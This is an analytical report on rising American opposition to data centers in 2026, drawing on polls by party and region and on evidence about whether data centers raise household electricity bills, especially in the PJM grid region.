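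National groups openly play a supporting role in local fights. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy organization, has worked with Texas opposition groups and tracks the counties that have asked the state for more information, at least 34 of them, according to The Texas Tribune. Evan Sutton, who runs the communications firm Firekit Campaigns, has helped opponents in different states find one another.

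People who work for outside groups sometimes have local roots. Ben Murray, a researcher at Food & Water Watch, was about to build a house on his great-grandmother's land in Adams County when he learned of plans for a data center two miles away, as he recounts in the group's *Inside the Fight to Stop a Data Center in Ohio* (2026). The group wants a national halt, which many of his conservative neighbors might not support. They can still work together against the Adams County site as long as nobody has to support the national halt to take part.

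Threats are a more serious problem than outside help. In April, an Indianapolis councilman who had voted for a data center said a gunman had fired 13 shots into his home, Tavernise reported. A note at the scene read "No Data Centers." Nobody was hurt. The Michigan letter writer described death threats against township officials and said others had resigned because of the pressure. Many of these officials already had few resources. Lise Blades, a trustee in Lyon Township, Michigan, said state officials had not answered calls for help. Intimidation could drive away moderate allies, and it gives developers a reason to portray peaceful opponents as dangerous.

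### How far the cooperation changes politics

Kolhatkar argued that the fight was bringing Americans together. The best personal examples of this come from Michigan. When a conservative friend dismissed data center opponents as "a bunch of stinky hippies," Wagner replied that he guessed he was one of them. Wagner still considers himself conservative but no longer feels Republican, partly because of the data center. Kelly Coleman, a nurse in Saline Township who usually votes for Democrats, said she didn't know how she would vote in November.

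These individual stories probably overstate how often data center opponents work across party lines, because reporters look for striking cases and are less likely to write about a Trump voter who campaigns with other Trump voters. The stories are still real examples of people cooperating with someone they would once have avoided. The evidence from these five places supports the claim of unity on particular projects and rules, but much less on politics in general.

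Partisanship could also divide opponents of data centers as the issue becomes more prominent, as it divided the alliance against fracking. Megan Mullin, a public policy professor at UCLA, told Grist that once an issue attracts broad political attention, "the forces of partisanship tend to overwhelm everything else."

Before the election, Miller praised Tucker and said Democrats were right about data centers, but he would not endorse any Democrats. He told The Texas Tribune that he might leave some Republicans' races blank on his ballot.

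## How far opposition crosses party lines

The three-quarters figure in Kolhatkar's column comes from a poll for Heatmap Pro, the research service of the climate news site Heatmap. The polling firm Embold Research texted registered voters in all 50 states and Washington, D.C., from August 8 to 13, 2026, and 2,045 answered online. NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* reports that 75 percent would oppose a new data center near where they live, and more than 60 percent would strongly oppose it. The margin of sampling error was 2.3 percentage points.

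Heatmap had asked an identically worded question three times before. In August 2025, 43 percent of respondents said they would support a nearby data center and 42 percent said they would oppose one. Opposition reached 51 percent in February 2026 and 71 percent in May. TechSpot's *71% of Americans now oppose data centers near their homes* reported the May result. Of the year's 33-point rise in opposition, 20 points came between February and May, before Governor Hochul's pause in New York and Trump's post about "backwards and poor" towns. Strong support fell from 13 percent to 4 percent over the year. Adam Carlson, founding partner of the polling firm Zenith Polls, told his followers that he didn't think he had ever seen opinion shift so quickly on an issue, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site.

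Heatmap reported that net support for a nearby data center, the share in favor minus the share opposed, was −43 points among Republicans, −65 among independents and −75 among Democrats. If 10 percent of Republicans were undecided, −43 would mean that about two thirds were opposed and a little under a quarter were in favor.

Net support among rural voters was −63, lower than their Republican lean might suggest. If rural voters were 60 percent Republican, 30 percent Democratic and 10 percent independent, and each group answered as it did nationally, net support would be about −55. Rural voters may therefore dislike the idea slightly more than their party mix would predict, though the difference is small enough to be sampling error.

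### Near home or anywhere

Kolhatkar described these respondents as opposed to data centers and left out "near where they live." The omission could matter a great deal, because a person can want the country to build data centers but not want one next door.

In February 2026, Blue Rose Research, a Democratic-aligned firm, asked a question that distinguishes the two positions. Fifty-two percent of respondents would not support data centers near areas where people live. Another 8 percent had no general objection but would not support one in their own community, and 16 percent supported them even there, according to Climate Power's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026). Only about one in seven opponents, therefore, objected solely to having one in their own community. This favors Kolhatkar's reading, but all the options concerned sites near homes, so someone who chose the first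 could still accept a data center far from any homes.

Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) is a better test because the firm asked the same voters about data centers across the country, in their local area and on property near their homes. The latest survey, in April 2026, covered 2,702 registered voters.

| Where the data center would go | March 2025 | December 2025 | April 2026 |
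|---|---|---|---|
| Across the United States | 65% support, 14% oppose | 45% support, 42% oppose | About 36% support, 53% oppose |
| In the local area | 51% support, 26% oppose | 36% support, 52% oppose | 25–26% support, 65% oppose |
| On property near home | 37% support, 40% oppose | 23% support, 64% oppose | 17–18% support, 73–74% oppose |

In April, opposition was about 20 points higher when the data center would be near home. But opposition to building across the country had grown by 39 points in 13 months, at least as much as opposition to building nearby. If people had only been protecting their own neighborhoods, national opposition would have grown much less.

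Other polls differ on whether a majority opposes the national build-out. In June, Climate Power's *Data Center Survey Memo* (2026) found that 43 percent of voters supported building data centers in the United States and 34 percent opposed it, although most of the same voters opposed it in their own communities. YouGov's *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community* (2026) found in late August that 51 percent of Americans considered new data centers bad for the country and 20 percent considered them good. The Inquirer's *6 in 10 Pennsylvania voters oppose data center development, new poll finds* (2026) reported an August poll of likely Pennsylvania voters in which 6 in 10 opposed the country building data centers for AI, including 8 in 10 of the youngest voters. When Kolhatkar wrote, a fair summary would have been that about half opposed data centers and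 about three quarters opposed one near home.

People who dislike data centers may still favor different policies. In July, a Morning Consult poll of 2,202 registered voters included a middle option between limiting and supporting construction. Forty-two percent chose it, saying that data centers bring benefits but should disclose their energy use and follow stronger rules. Another 29 percent wanted communities to limit construction, and 14 percent wanted communities to support it. *Data Center National Polling* (2026), from ARI, an advocacy group that favors AI regulation, combined the first two groups and reported that 71 percent wanted "stronger rules or limits on construction." That is accurate, but most of the 71 percent chose stronger rules, so they can't all be counted as supporters of a moratorium.

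Voters may also want local governments, but not the federal government, to refuse data centers. In July, Rasmussen Reports' *Data Centers* reported that a majority didn't want a data center as a neighbor and didn't want Congress involved.

### Why the totals differ

In the second half of 2026, between 41 and 75 percent of Americans opposed a nearby data center, depending on the poll. Part of the range comes from real changes in opinion over the year, and much of the rest depends on whether pollsters let people decline to take a side.

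Two polls from the same few weeks found similar levels of opposition among people who took a side, though only one offered a neutral answer. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that in March, 71 percent opposed AI data centers in their area and barely a quarter were in favor. Gallup offered no neutral answer. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania did offer one in a survey that ended the same month, and found 49 percent opposed, 21 percent in favor and about 30 percent in between. Among people who took a side, opponents make up 70 percent in Annenberg's survey and a little over 70 percent in Gallup's. Change Research's question about the local area gives 72 percent for April.

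The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked its question again between June 16 and July 19. Opposition had risen to 61 percent and support had fallen to 14 percent, according to its *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026). Among respondents who took a side, 81 percent were now opposed, compared with 83 percent in CNBC's October poll, as summarized in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026).

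Opposition rises when a firm asks the same people about a closer site, as Change Research did, but other differences can outweigh distance when comparing polls from different firms. POLITICO's *Poll* (2026) found 50 percent opposition in October to data centers within three miles of home, while CNBC found 63 percent that same month when it asked about ten miles.

One difference between the polls is whom they interview. Heatmap and Change Research interview registered voters, who follow politics more than other adults and probably have firmer views, while POLITICO, Gallup and YouGov interview adults in general. This can't be the whole explanation either. Rasmussen Reports also interviews voters, but its *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* found only 57 percent opposed after the election.

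The table also includes the July poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, described in *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026), and POLITICO's earlier results, as given in the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* (2026). YouGov's party figures come from an earlier poll, taken from May 29 to June 1 and covered in The Common Sense's *Americans Divided On New Data Centers* (2026).

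| Poll | Date in 2026 | Sample | What people judged | Result | Party split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | March 2–18 | 1,000 adults | AI data centers in their area | 71% oppose | Strongly oppose: Democrats 56%, independents 48%, Republicans 39% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16–July 19 | 1,320 adult citizens | New data centers in their area | 61% oppose, 14% support | Oppose: Democrats 69%, independents 53%, Republicans 54% |
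| POLITICO, from the Washington Examiner | January | Adults | One within 3 miles | 28% oppose, 37% support | Oppose: Harris voters 33%, Trump voters 26% |
| POLITICO, from the Washington Examiner | July | Adults | One within 3 miles | 41% oppose, 24% support | Oppose: Harris voters 53%, Trump voters 33% |
| POLITICO | October | Adults | One within 3 miles | 50% oppose | – |
| AP-NORC, from Ramakrishnan and Sanders | July 6–24 | 3,424 adults | A limit on the number of new data centers | About 60% support a limit | Most Democrats and most Republicans support it |
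| YouGov | August 28–31 | Adults | One in their community | Nearly two thirds oppose | Net view of new data centers for the country, June: Harris voters −46, Trump voters −10 |
| CNBC, from Political Wire | October | Voters | An AI data center within 10 miles | 63% oppose, 13% support | Support: Democrats 4%, Republicans and Republican leaners 24% |
| Rasmussen Reports | November | Voters | Local construction | 57% oppose | – |

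### Both parties moved, Democrats further

In POLITICO's polls, the partisan gap in opposition to a data center within three miles grew from 7 points in January to 20 in July. Opposition rose from 26 to 33 percent among people who had voted for Trump in 2024, and from 33 to 53 percent among people who had voted for Kamala Harris. *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds* (Long and Blaeser, 2026) describes attitudes as more sour and more "politically polarized."

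Change Research found less divergence over an earlier period. Between December and April, support for building data centers nationally fell from 56 percent to around 50 percent among Republican voters, and from 33 to about 24 percent among Democrats. The gap was 23 points in December and between 23 and 29 in April, depending on which version of the question people saw. The parties may have diverged mostly in late spring and summer, but the two firms' questions differ too much to be sure.

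In an earlier poll, Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers*, 36 percent of respondents supported a data center in their local community, 32 percent opposed one and the rest were unsure. Net support was +15 among Republicans and −5 among Democrats, compared with −43 and −75 in Heatmap's August poll. Comparing two pollsters is rough, but differences in wording and sampling would hardly account for a fall of nearly 60 points among Republicans. Net support fell 70 points among Democrats, so on this comparison the gap between the parties grew from 20 points to 32. Annenberg's survey also found a significant rise in opposition in both parties, according to WHYY's *Opposition to data center construction is rising sharply, survey says*.

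Trump's association with data centers probably explains some of the gap. In POLITICO's January poll, 61 percent of Trump voters and 49 percent of Harris voters supported a plan to build more data centers in the United States, E&E News reported. When the question described the plan as a push by Trump to develop AI, support fell to 28 percent among Harris voters and from 36 to 15 percent among people undecided about the midterms. Trump then spent the summer promoting data centers, which gave Democrats without a strong view on them a reason to form one.

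The change among Republicans is more surprising, since a president's supporters usually move toward his position. Charles Franklin, who runs the Marquette Law School poll in Wisconsin, called the backlash the fastest development in his 15 years of polling the state. He said data centers "don't have a partisan friend," according to Pluribus News' *Data centers plunge in popularity as energy costs rise*.

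Polls differ on whether most Republicans oppose a nearby data center. A third of Trump voters were opposed in POLITICO's July poll, compared with 54 percent of Republicans in Annenberg's and 60 percent in the July Fox News poll. Among supporters of Trump's MAGA movement, CNBC found 40 percent against a data center within ten miles and 29 percent in favor. Few Republicans want one, but many are undecided or don't mind. Democrats are much closer to unanimous, with 80 percent against and 4 percent in favor in the same poll. Gallup found that they also feel more strongly about it.

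Republicans also distinguish more than Democrats do between building data centers locally and building them nationally. In Change Research's April survey, about half of Republican voters supported building them nationally, while 53 to 55 percent opposed building them locally. Democrats opposed both by wide margins. YouGov found a similar pattern in June, with Trump voters only slightly negative about the effect of new data centers on the country. The parties therefore agree most about local construction, which town councils consider, and less about national construction, which Sanders's bill addresses. This matches the difference between conservatives who want a local veto and progressives who want a national halt.

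In the AP-NORC poll, however, most Republicans supported limiting the number of new data centers. But a limit is much milder than a halt, and respondents didn't have to choose who would set it. In the same poll, about 8 in 10 Democrats would require data centers to use clean energy such as wind or solar, compared with 56 percent of Republicans.

Differences between other groups are smaller or less consistent than the difference between parties. Gallup found little difference by age, race, education, income or urban and rural residence, but Annenberg found more opposition among adults under 30 (70 percent) than among those 65 and older (57 percent). In Gallup's regional results, opposition ranged from 63 percent in the West to 76 percent in the Midwest. Fifty-five percent of women were strongly opposed, compared with 43 percent of men.

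### Are people judging the building or AI?

The facility experiment by the University of Virginia's National Security Institute is the best evidence that opposition is really about AI. The researchers randomly varied which facility people considered and concluded that only data centers led people to judge a whole industry. Random assignment makes the groups otherwise alike, so if people react differently to a data center than to a warehouse, the facility caused the difference. It is less certain that people are judging AI, because researchers can't randomly assign opinions of AI and must rely on which attitudes go together.

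Gallup's results fit the idea that data centers face some opposition that other large facilities don't. In the same March survey, 53 percent opposed a nuclear power plant in their area, far fewer than the 71 percent who opposed a data center. Opposition to a local nuclear plant has never exceeded 63 percent since Gallup began asking in 2001. A nuclear plant also takes up land, draws cooling water and worries its neighbors, but it isn't associated with AI. By August 2026, data centers ranked last of ten kinds of development in a Public First survey, according to ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development*.

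Data centers had polled better in late 2025. Stephen Ansolabehere's November 2025 survey, described by Harvard's Salata Institute, measured local support for four types of facility on a scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support). Data centers scored 0.51, behind e-commerce warehouses at 0.61 and car factories at 0.57 but well ahead of petrochemical plants at 0.37. Most respondents expected a data center to raise electricity prices and pollution, but nearly two thirds expected it to bring long-term jobs.

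Ansolabehere then compared which of these beliefs best predicted support. People who thought a data center would lower electricity prices were 36 points more likely to support it than people who thought it would raise them. That relationship shrank by about half once he accounted for beliefs about pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life. Expected quality of life predicted support nearly three times as strongly as any other belief. This finding is of limited use for explaining opposition, because "it would make life here worse" is close to a restatement of "I don't want it here," and a person could give that answer because they dislike AI or because they dislike noise.

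Annenberg's survey is the main evidence against the Virginia conclusion. Opposition to local data centers rose 12 points in about four months, while views of AI barely changed. The share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over ten years was 42 percent in the spring and 39 percent in the summer, a difference within the margin of error. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at 68 percent. If opposition to data centers depended only on opinion of AI, it should have barely changed too.

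Annenberg also compared people by how much they used AI. Of those who never used it, 54 percent expected it to harm the country, compared with 29 percent of heavy users. But the two groups opposed a local data center at similar rates, 64 and 60 percent respectively. At first sight, this suggests that people's opinion of AI has little effect on whether they oppose a local data center.

Annenberg's result suggests a limit on how much views of AI affect opposition, without ruling out an effect. The two groups differed by 25 points in their pessimism about AI and by 4 points in their opposition to data centers. If using AI affects opposition only by changing people's view of AI, then pessimists would have to be about 16 points more likely than everyone else to oppose a data center (16 percent of 25 is 4). Even with a gap that large, about 55 percent of people who aren't pessimistic about AI would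 oppose a data center nearby. Because the groups are small, the true link could be much stronger, or could be zero.

The two findings are mostly compatible because they rest on different comparisons. The Virginia researchers compared different facilities at one time, while Annenberg compared two times. Dislike of AI can make a data center less welcome than a warehouse in any given month, even if something else made data centers less welcome in July than in March.

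One possible defense of the Virginia conclusion is that people disliked AI all along and only gradually learned that it runs on data centers. Change Research's April survey partly tests this, because it used two versions of its questions, in part to see whether mentioning AI made a difference. Nationally, 55 percent opposed data centers when the question mentioned AI, and 51 percent did when it described them only as places that store and process data. For local sites, the wording made almost no difference. By April, most voters had apparently either connected data centers with AI or objected to them without making that connection, and opposition kept growing afterward.

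More likely, people came to expect more harm from the data centers themselves. Kennedy (2026) reported in *Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative* that the share of Americans who thought data centers were bad for the environment and energy costs had risen since January. Public First also found that more people saw them as a drain on resources. In the AP-NORC poll, the share highly concerned about AI's environmental effects rose from 41 to 53 percent in a year, mostly because concern grew among Democrats. Annenberg's question about AI's effect on the whole country over a decade was probably too broad to pick up this change in beliefs.

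Pollsters disagree about whether opinion of AI held steady. Boudreau (2026), in *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical*, reported that AI's favorability had dropped dramatically between December and September in surveys by Navigator, a progressive polling project. Both results could be correct, because Navigator covered a longer period than Annenberg and asked whether people liked AI, while Annenberg asked what it would do to the country. If Navigator's is the better measure, falling opinion of AI may have contributed somewhat to the rise.

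### The reasons opponents give

In a follow-up web survey in April, Gallup asked opponents to explain their views in their own words. Half mentioned the use of resources, including 18 percent who named water and 18 percent who named energy, and 22 percent mentioned quality of life. Only 14 percent expressed negative views of AI, according to The Washington Times (2026). People don't always know why they dislike something, and "it uses too much water" may be easier to say than a general unease about technology companies. Still, the answers are evidence against the idea that most opponents object mainly to AI.

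Concern about the environment also predicts opposition better than concern about energy does. Gallup found that 78 percent of people who worried about the quality of the environment opposed data centers, compared with 52 percent of those who didn't. The difference was only 8 points between people who worried about the availability and affordability of energy and those who didn't.

In the Virginia institute's June survey of 3,200 adults, "water" and "power" were by far the most common words among data center opponents in both parties, though Democrats used "environment" much more often than Republicans. The parties agree less than the institute's phrase "speaking the same language" implies, since people who share a worry about water can still disagree about what else the government should protect.

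Views of AI may also influence opposition to data centers more in one party than in the other. In CNBC's October poll, nearly 55 percent of MAGA supporters wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulations, and 27 percent wanted a pause. MAGA supporters also opposed a nearby data center by 40 to 29 percent. Many of them evidently like the technology but don't want a data center nearby, so a general dislike of AI can't explain their opposition. Democrats are more likely to object to both.

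### Few opponents live near a data center

Only 8 percent of opponents live near a data center, according to *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally* (Bove, 2026). The figure comes from a survey of 6,872 registered voters that Milltown Partners, a public affairs and communications firm, conducted from May 10 to 20. *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (Axios, 2026) explains that the firm recruited respondents from online panels and interviewed extra people in Texas, Georgia, Michigan, California and North Carolina. Those states have data center projects under way, so without the extra interviews the sample might have included even fewer people who live near a data center.

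Milltown concluded that wider worries about AI, large technology companies and economic fairness contributed more to opposition than living near a data center did, according to RCPmag's *Survey Finds AI Skepticism Is Fueling Opposition* (2026). The point about proximity is true in one sense, because three quarters of voters can't be reacting to noise from a data center near their own homes.

But the 8 percent figure can't show whether living near a data center makes people more hostile to it without the share of supporters who live near one. If that share is also 8 percent, proximity makes no difference, but if it is only 2 percent, proximity makes a large difference. The figure also doesn't rule out "not in my backyard" feeling. Heatmap asked people to imagine a data center near where they live, so someone a hundred miles from the nearest one can still object for entirely local reasons.

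Most of these opinions therefore rest on news, social media and conversation rather than experience. In June, Climate Power found that one voter in five had heard nothing about data centers, and CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* reported that few people claimed to know a lot about them. Kennedy found in September that many were still unsure. Opinions based on so little can change again, possibly in the industry's favor. But about four in five opponents in Heatmap's August poll were strongly opposed, which makes a quick reversal less likely.

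## Do data centers raise household electricity bills?

Data centers have raised electricity bills in PJM Interconnection's region by roughly $9 a month for an average home in 2026. PJM runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, from New Jersey to Illinois, and in Washington, D.C. Nationally, the effect of data centers up to 2024 or 2025 was small, and researchers disagree about whether they raised or lowered bills. The effect depends largely on whether a region has spare power plants and power lines, and on who pays for new ones.

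### What a bill pays for

A household bill mostly covers four costs. Energy is the cost of generating each kilowatt-hour, largely fuel. Capacity is what power plants are paid to be available at peak demand, whether or not they run. Transmission is the high-voltage network that carries power over long distances, and distribution is the local network of poles, wires and transformers. Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, reports in its *Market Monitor Report* (2026) that energy made up 64 percent of PJM's wholesale cost of power in the first half of 2026, and capacity and transmission about 17 percent each. Distribution is added on top of the wholesale cost.

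A new data center raises energy prices in the short run because grid operators must turn on more expensive plants, and the most expensive plant running generally sets the price for everyone. If developers respond by building plants that are cheaper to run, the price can fall again. Capacity becomes expensive when demand grows faster than supply. New transmission lines add costs, but existing lines cost about the same however much power they carry, so a big new customer can cover part of a cost that households would otherwise pay. Distribution costs change least, since the largest data centers usually connect straight to the high-voltage network.

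### The same data center under different rules

A hypothetical utility serves 100,000 homes that each use 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year. Its lines and substations cost $60 million a year, or $600 per home. Then a data center opens that uses as much electricity as all the homes together, running steadily at about 114 megawatts. The utility spends another $30 million a year on equipment to serve it, so regulators now have $90 million a year to divide between the homes and the data center.

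One rule divides the cost by electricity used over the year. The data center pays half, and each home saves $150.

Another rule divides the cost by demand in the busiest hour of the year. Suppose households use twice their average in that hour, or 228 megawatts. At full power, the data center accounts for a third of the peak and pays $30 million, which leaves household bills unchanged. But if it switches half its servers to its own generators for that hour, its share falls to a fifth. Households pay the rest, because the utility still had to build for the data center's full power.

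| How regulators divide the $90 million | Data center pays | Each home pays | Change for each home |
|---|---|---|---|
| By electricity used over the year | $45 million | $450 | −$150 |
| By demand in the busiest hour, data center at full power | $30 million | $600 | $0 |
| By demand in the busiest hour, data center at half power | $18 million | $720 | +$120 |

The data center adds $30 million in costs. Households break even if it pays that amount, gain if it pays more, and lose if it pays less.

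In the example so far, the market price of power stays the same. If the data center raises that price by half a cent per kilowatt-hour, each home pays another $50 a year under every rule. A rise of 1.5 cents would cancel the saving in the first row.

### Capacity prices in PJM

PJM forecasts peak demand and holds an auction to buy enough capacity to meet it. The plants it selects generally receive the same price, so a shortage makes all capacity more expensive, including the capacity that households already needed. In the July 2026 auction, PJM bought 138,318 megawatts of capacity for $16.4 billion to cover June 2028 through May 2029, according to Southern Maryland News Net's *Data Center Power Demand Expected to Add Billions in Costs* (2026).

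Monitoring Analytics estimated what the auction would have cost without existing and forecast data centers, and attributed $6.3 billion, or 38 percent of the total, to them. Data centers' forecast demand was 21,470 megawatts, equal to about 16 percent of the capacity that PJM bought, but their share of the cost was much larger because they also raised the price of everyone else's capacity. Over the last four auctions, Monitoring Analytics attributed $29.4 billion to data centers, or 46 percent of all capacity charges. These estimates may be somewhat high, because some old plants might have closed without data centers, which would have tightened supply.

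Households don't pay all of this, since businesses and the data centers themselves also buy capacity. Utility Dive (2026) reported that the effect was $10.48 per megawatt-hour, or 9 percent of the wholesale cost, when spread over all the electricity PJM customers used from January through July 2026. A home that uses 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year would pay about $9 more a month if the utility passed this on evenly, which is close to the $10 increase that halved support for a local data center in the poll mentioned earlier. The estimate leaves out anything data centers add to energy or transmission costs.

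Bills in 2026 reflect earlier auctions, and customers won't start paying for the July auction until June 2028. *Rising Demand from Data Centers Driving Reliability, Cost Concerns*, by the environmental group NRDC, projected much larger increases, with capacity costs reaching a cumulative $163 billion through 2033, or $70 a month for the average household. That projection depends heavily on how many of the planned data centers open.

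About $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion in costs that the monitor attributed to data centers in the December 2025 auction was for data centers that companies had not yet built, Utility Dive reported. If a developer cancels a project, customers may already have committed to pay for its capacity. State ratepayer advocates and the monitor therefore asked PJM in November 2026 to delay its December auction until it had removed data centers from the forecast, according to *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 2026).

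The Maryland Office of People's Counsel, the state's advocate for utility customers, raised the issue of PJM's demand forecast in an August letter, *Base Residual Auction for 2029/2030* (2026). The office cited PJM's new vetting of large customers and the "adverse and worsening climate for local approvals of data centers." Local refusals could lower capacity prices across the region if PJM reduced its forecast to reflect them.

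Some analysts blame PJM more than data centers. *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake* (Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) reconstructs the model that PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy, and estimates that errors in it cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. This explanation is compatible with the monitor's, because the monitor estimated what the auctions would have cost without data centers, while Boswall and colleagues estimated what they would have cost with a better model. The two estimates probably overlap, since a badly designed auction can make every added megawatt more expensive.

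High prices should attract new power plants, which would eventually bring prices down. But New Jersey's utility regulator found in *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026) that obstacles outside the market are slowing construction. PJM expects its summer peak to grow from 156 gigawatts in 2026 to 183 by 2030, so the shortage could last for years.

### The cost of new lines

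The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, searched planning documents from across the PJM region for transmission costs that utilities had not reported separately. *Data Centers Are Already Increasing Your Energy Bills* (Jacobs, 2025) identifies 130 cases of utilities connecting data centers to the grid. These connection costs totaled $4.3 billion in 2024 in Illinois, Maryland, New Jersey, Ohio, Pennsylvania, Virginia and West Virginia. Utility Dive reported that the costs fall into what the group calls a "regulatory gap" and that all of a utility's customers typically share them.

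The $4.3 billion is the cost of projects approved in one year, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *New UCS Analysis Reveals Billions of Dollars in Unreported Data Center Costs* (2025). Customers pay for lines over decades. If they repay about 9 percent of the cost each year, they pay $390 million annually, or $6 for each of the 65 million people in PJM. Data centers pay part of this as customers. But each year's projects add to the total, and because the costs stay within a utility's territory, people in areas with many data centers could pay several times the average.

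Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University studied four major grids and about 4,000 existing and proposed data centers in a paper published in *Nature Energy* in November 2026. They estimated that data center growth led to $8.25 billion of infrastructure costs in 2025. Data centers paid 38 percent and residents paid most of the rest, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cornell Study* (2026). Lower-income rural households paid a disproportionate share, as CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers* (2026) reported. This matters because developers now want to build in many rural counties.

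Data centers that pay 38 percent of the costs they add are well below the break-even point in the worked example. The comparison isn't exact, because a data center also pays toward lines that the utility built before it arrived.

### What happened to prices nationally

The best evidence that data centers can lower bills comes from *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026). Two of the three researchers work at the Electric Power Research Institute, which the utility industry largely funds. The researchers wanted to avoid confusing cause and effect. Developers look for cheap power, so a simple comparison of states could make data centers appear to cause the low prices that attracted them.

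The study used the 1947 plan for the interstate highways to test whether data centers affect electricity prices. Fiber-optic cables tend to follow interstates, and data centers tend to follow the cables. Electricity prices in the 2010s could not have influenced the plan. If states with more planned highway miles got more data centers, and their prices then differed from those of otherwise similar states, data centers are a plausible cause. This is called an instrumental variables approach.

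Watten and colleagues estimated that from 2015 to 2024, every 10 percent increase in a state's data center capacity lowered average residential rates by about 0.4 percent. They suggested that data centers spread the grid's fixed costs over more electricity and led utilities to add plants with lower costs than the old ones. They calculated that growth in data centers had cut the average customer's rates by 6 percent between 2019 and 2024, but they used the estimate for the full ten years. Their estimate for 2019 to 2024 alone is half as large and implies a cut of about 3 percent.

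Because the highway plan never changes, it can't explain changes within a state over time, so the researchers had to compare different states in the same region. States with more highway miles may differ in ways that population and economic output don't capture. A simpler calculation that followed each state over time showed almost no effect. The finding that data centers did not raise average rates much before 2025 is therefore more secure than the finding that they lowered them.

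Earlier work from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research center, is consistent with this. Between 2019 and 2024, inflation-adjusted electricity prices fell in the states where demand grew fastest and generally rose in those where it shrank, according to the American Public Power Association. This is a correlation, and it covers all electricity demand, not just demand from data centers. The consultancy E3 noted in *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) that the laboratory's more recent results were similar except in PJM.

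Other researchers have found small increases. A working paper from Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania estimated that data centers that were added between 2020 and 2025 raised residential prices by $1.70 per megawatt-hour and industrial prices by $5.40 at the utilities it covered, according to *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices* (Nordqvist, 2026). An MIT working paper estimated the residential increase at 2.1 percent, according to *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (EconoTimes, 2026). Researchers at Georgia Tech found a small average increase in a subset of counties after the first data center arrived, according to E3.

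Timing may explain part of the disagreement. The Harvard and Pennsylvania data include 2025, when PJM's capacity prices jumped, while the highway study stops before then. Watten and colleagues warned that their result could reverse if utilities can't build enough. Manufacturers already have long waiting lists for gas turbines, transformers are scarce, tariffs have made solar panels more expensive, and the federal government has held up wind and solar approvals.

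Data centers use about 4.5 percent of the country's electricity, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory expects them to use between 9.5 and 15 percent by the end of the decade, according to *US data centers' electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says* (Marshall, 2026). A grid that had enough spare capacity for them in 2020 may have none left by 2030.

### Other reasons bills have gone up

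Residential rates rose 33 percent between 2019 and 2025, but most of that was general inflation. Lawrence Berkeley's 2026 update found that inflation-adjusted average retail prices were only 3 percent higher than in 2019 and 6 percent lower than in 2010 (summarized in Utility Dive, 2026).

California's rates rose the most, by more than 6 cents per kilowatt-hour after inflation, and much of the increase came from spending on power lines and wildfire protection. Maine's rates rose by more than 4 cents. In 2025, its customers were paying for storm repairs, community solar credits and more expensive natural gas. Falling sales also raised rates in California, New York and New England, because utilities had to recover their fixed costs from fewer kilowatt-hours.

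The Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University also lists storms and wildfires among the causes. Its *Electricity Affordability and Load Growth* argues that growing demand, including from data centers, speeds up these pressures and adds others. For example, a utility that has to replace an old substation anyway may build a bigger one because a data center is coming, which makes it hard to say how much of the cost belongs to the data center.

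Even in PJM, data centers explain only part of the recent increase. The wholesale cost of power rose from $76 per megawatt-hour in the first half of 2025 to $114.50 in the first half of 2026, and higher energy costs accounted for 61 percent of the rise. Much of the increase in energy costs came in January 2026, when energy averaged $155, compared with $56 in December and between $40 and $48 from March through June. Data centers draw similar amounts of power all year, so they can't explain a one-month spike by themselves, though they leave the grid with less spare capacity when winter demand jumps. Based on Monitoring Analytics' figures, data centers' effect on capacity prices accounts for at most 29 percent of the increase in wholesale cost.

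#### Why a doubled bill proves little

Data centers' effect on capacity prices in PJM is about 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, which is far too small to double a resident's bill the winter after a data center opens nearby. The average residential price in July 2026 was 18.31 cents per kilowatt-hour, so an average home would pay about $160 a month. For the price alone to double that bill, it would have to rise by another 18 cents.

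A doubled bill therefore usually means that something else changed. The household may have used much more electricity in a cold month, lost a fixed-price contract, or received a correction after several estimated readings. A resident can check whether the price per kilowatt-hour rose by dividing the bill by the kilowatt-hours used and comparing the result with the same month a year earlier. Even if it rose, fuel or storm repairs might account for the whole increase. To isolate the data center's effect, a researcher would need to find similar customers whom its growth didn't affect, which usually rules out neighbors on the same grid.

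Even if household bills stay the same, a data center may be adding to them, because they might have fallen without it.

### Where bills are most likely to rise

Texas, where the data center industry is growing fast, has no PJM-style capacity auction, so shortages mainly raise energy prices. In *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) modeled the effect of building all 371 announced Texas projects, which total 38.9 gigawatts, by 2030. They calculated the cheapest mix of new power plants and lines, then estimated prices from May through October. In the model, residential costs rose by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour with 2023 weather and by 1.28 to 2.26 cents with weather from other years.

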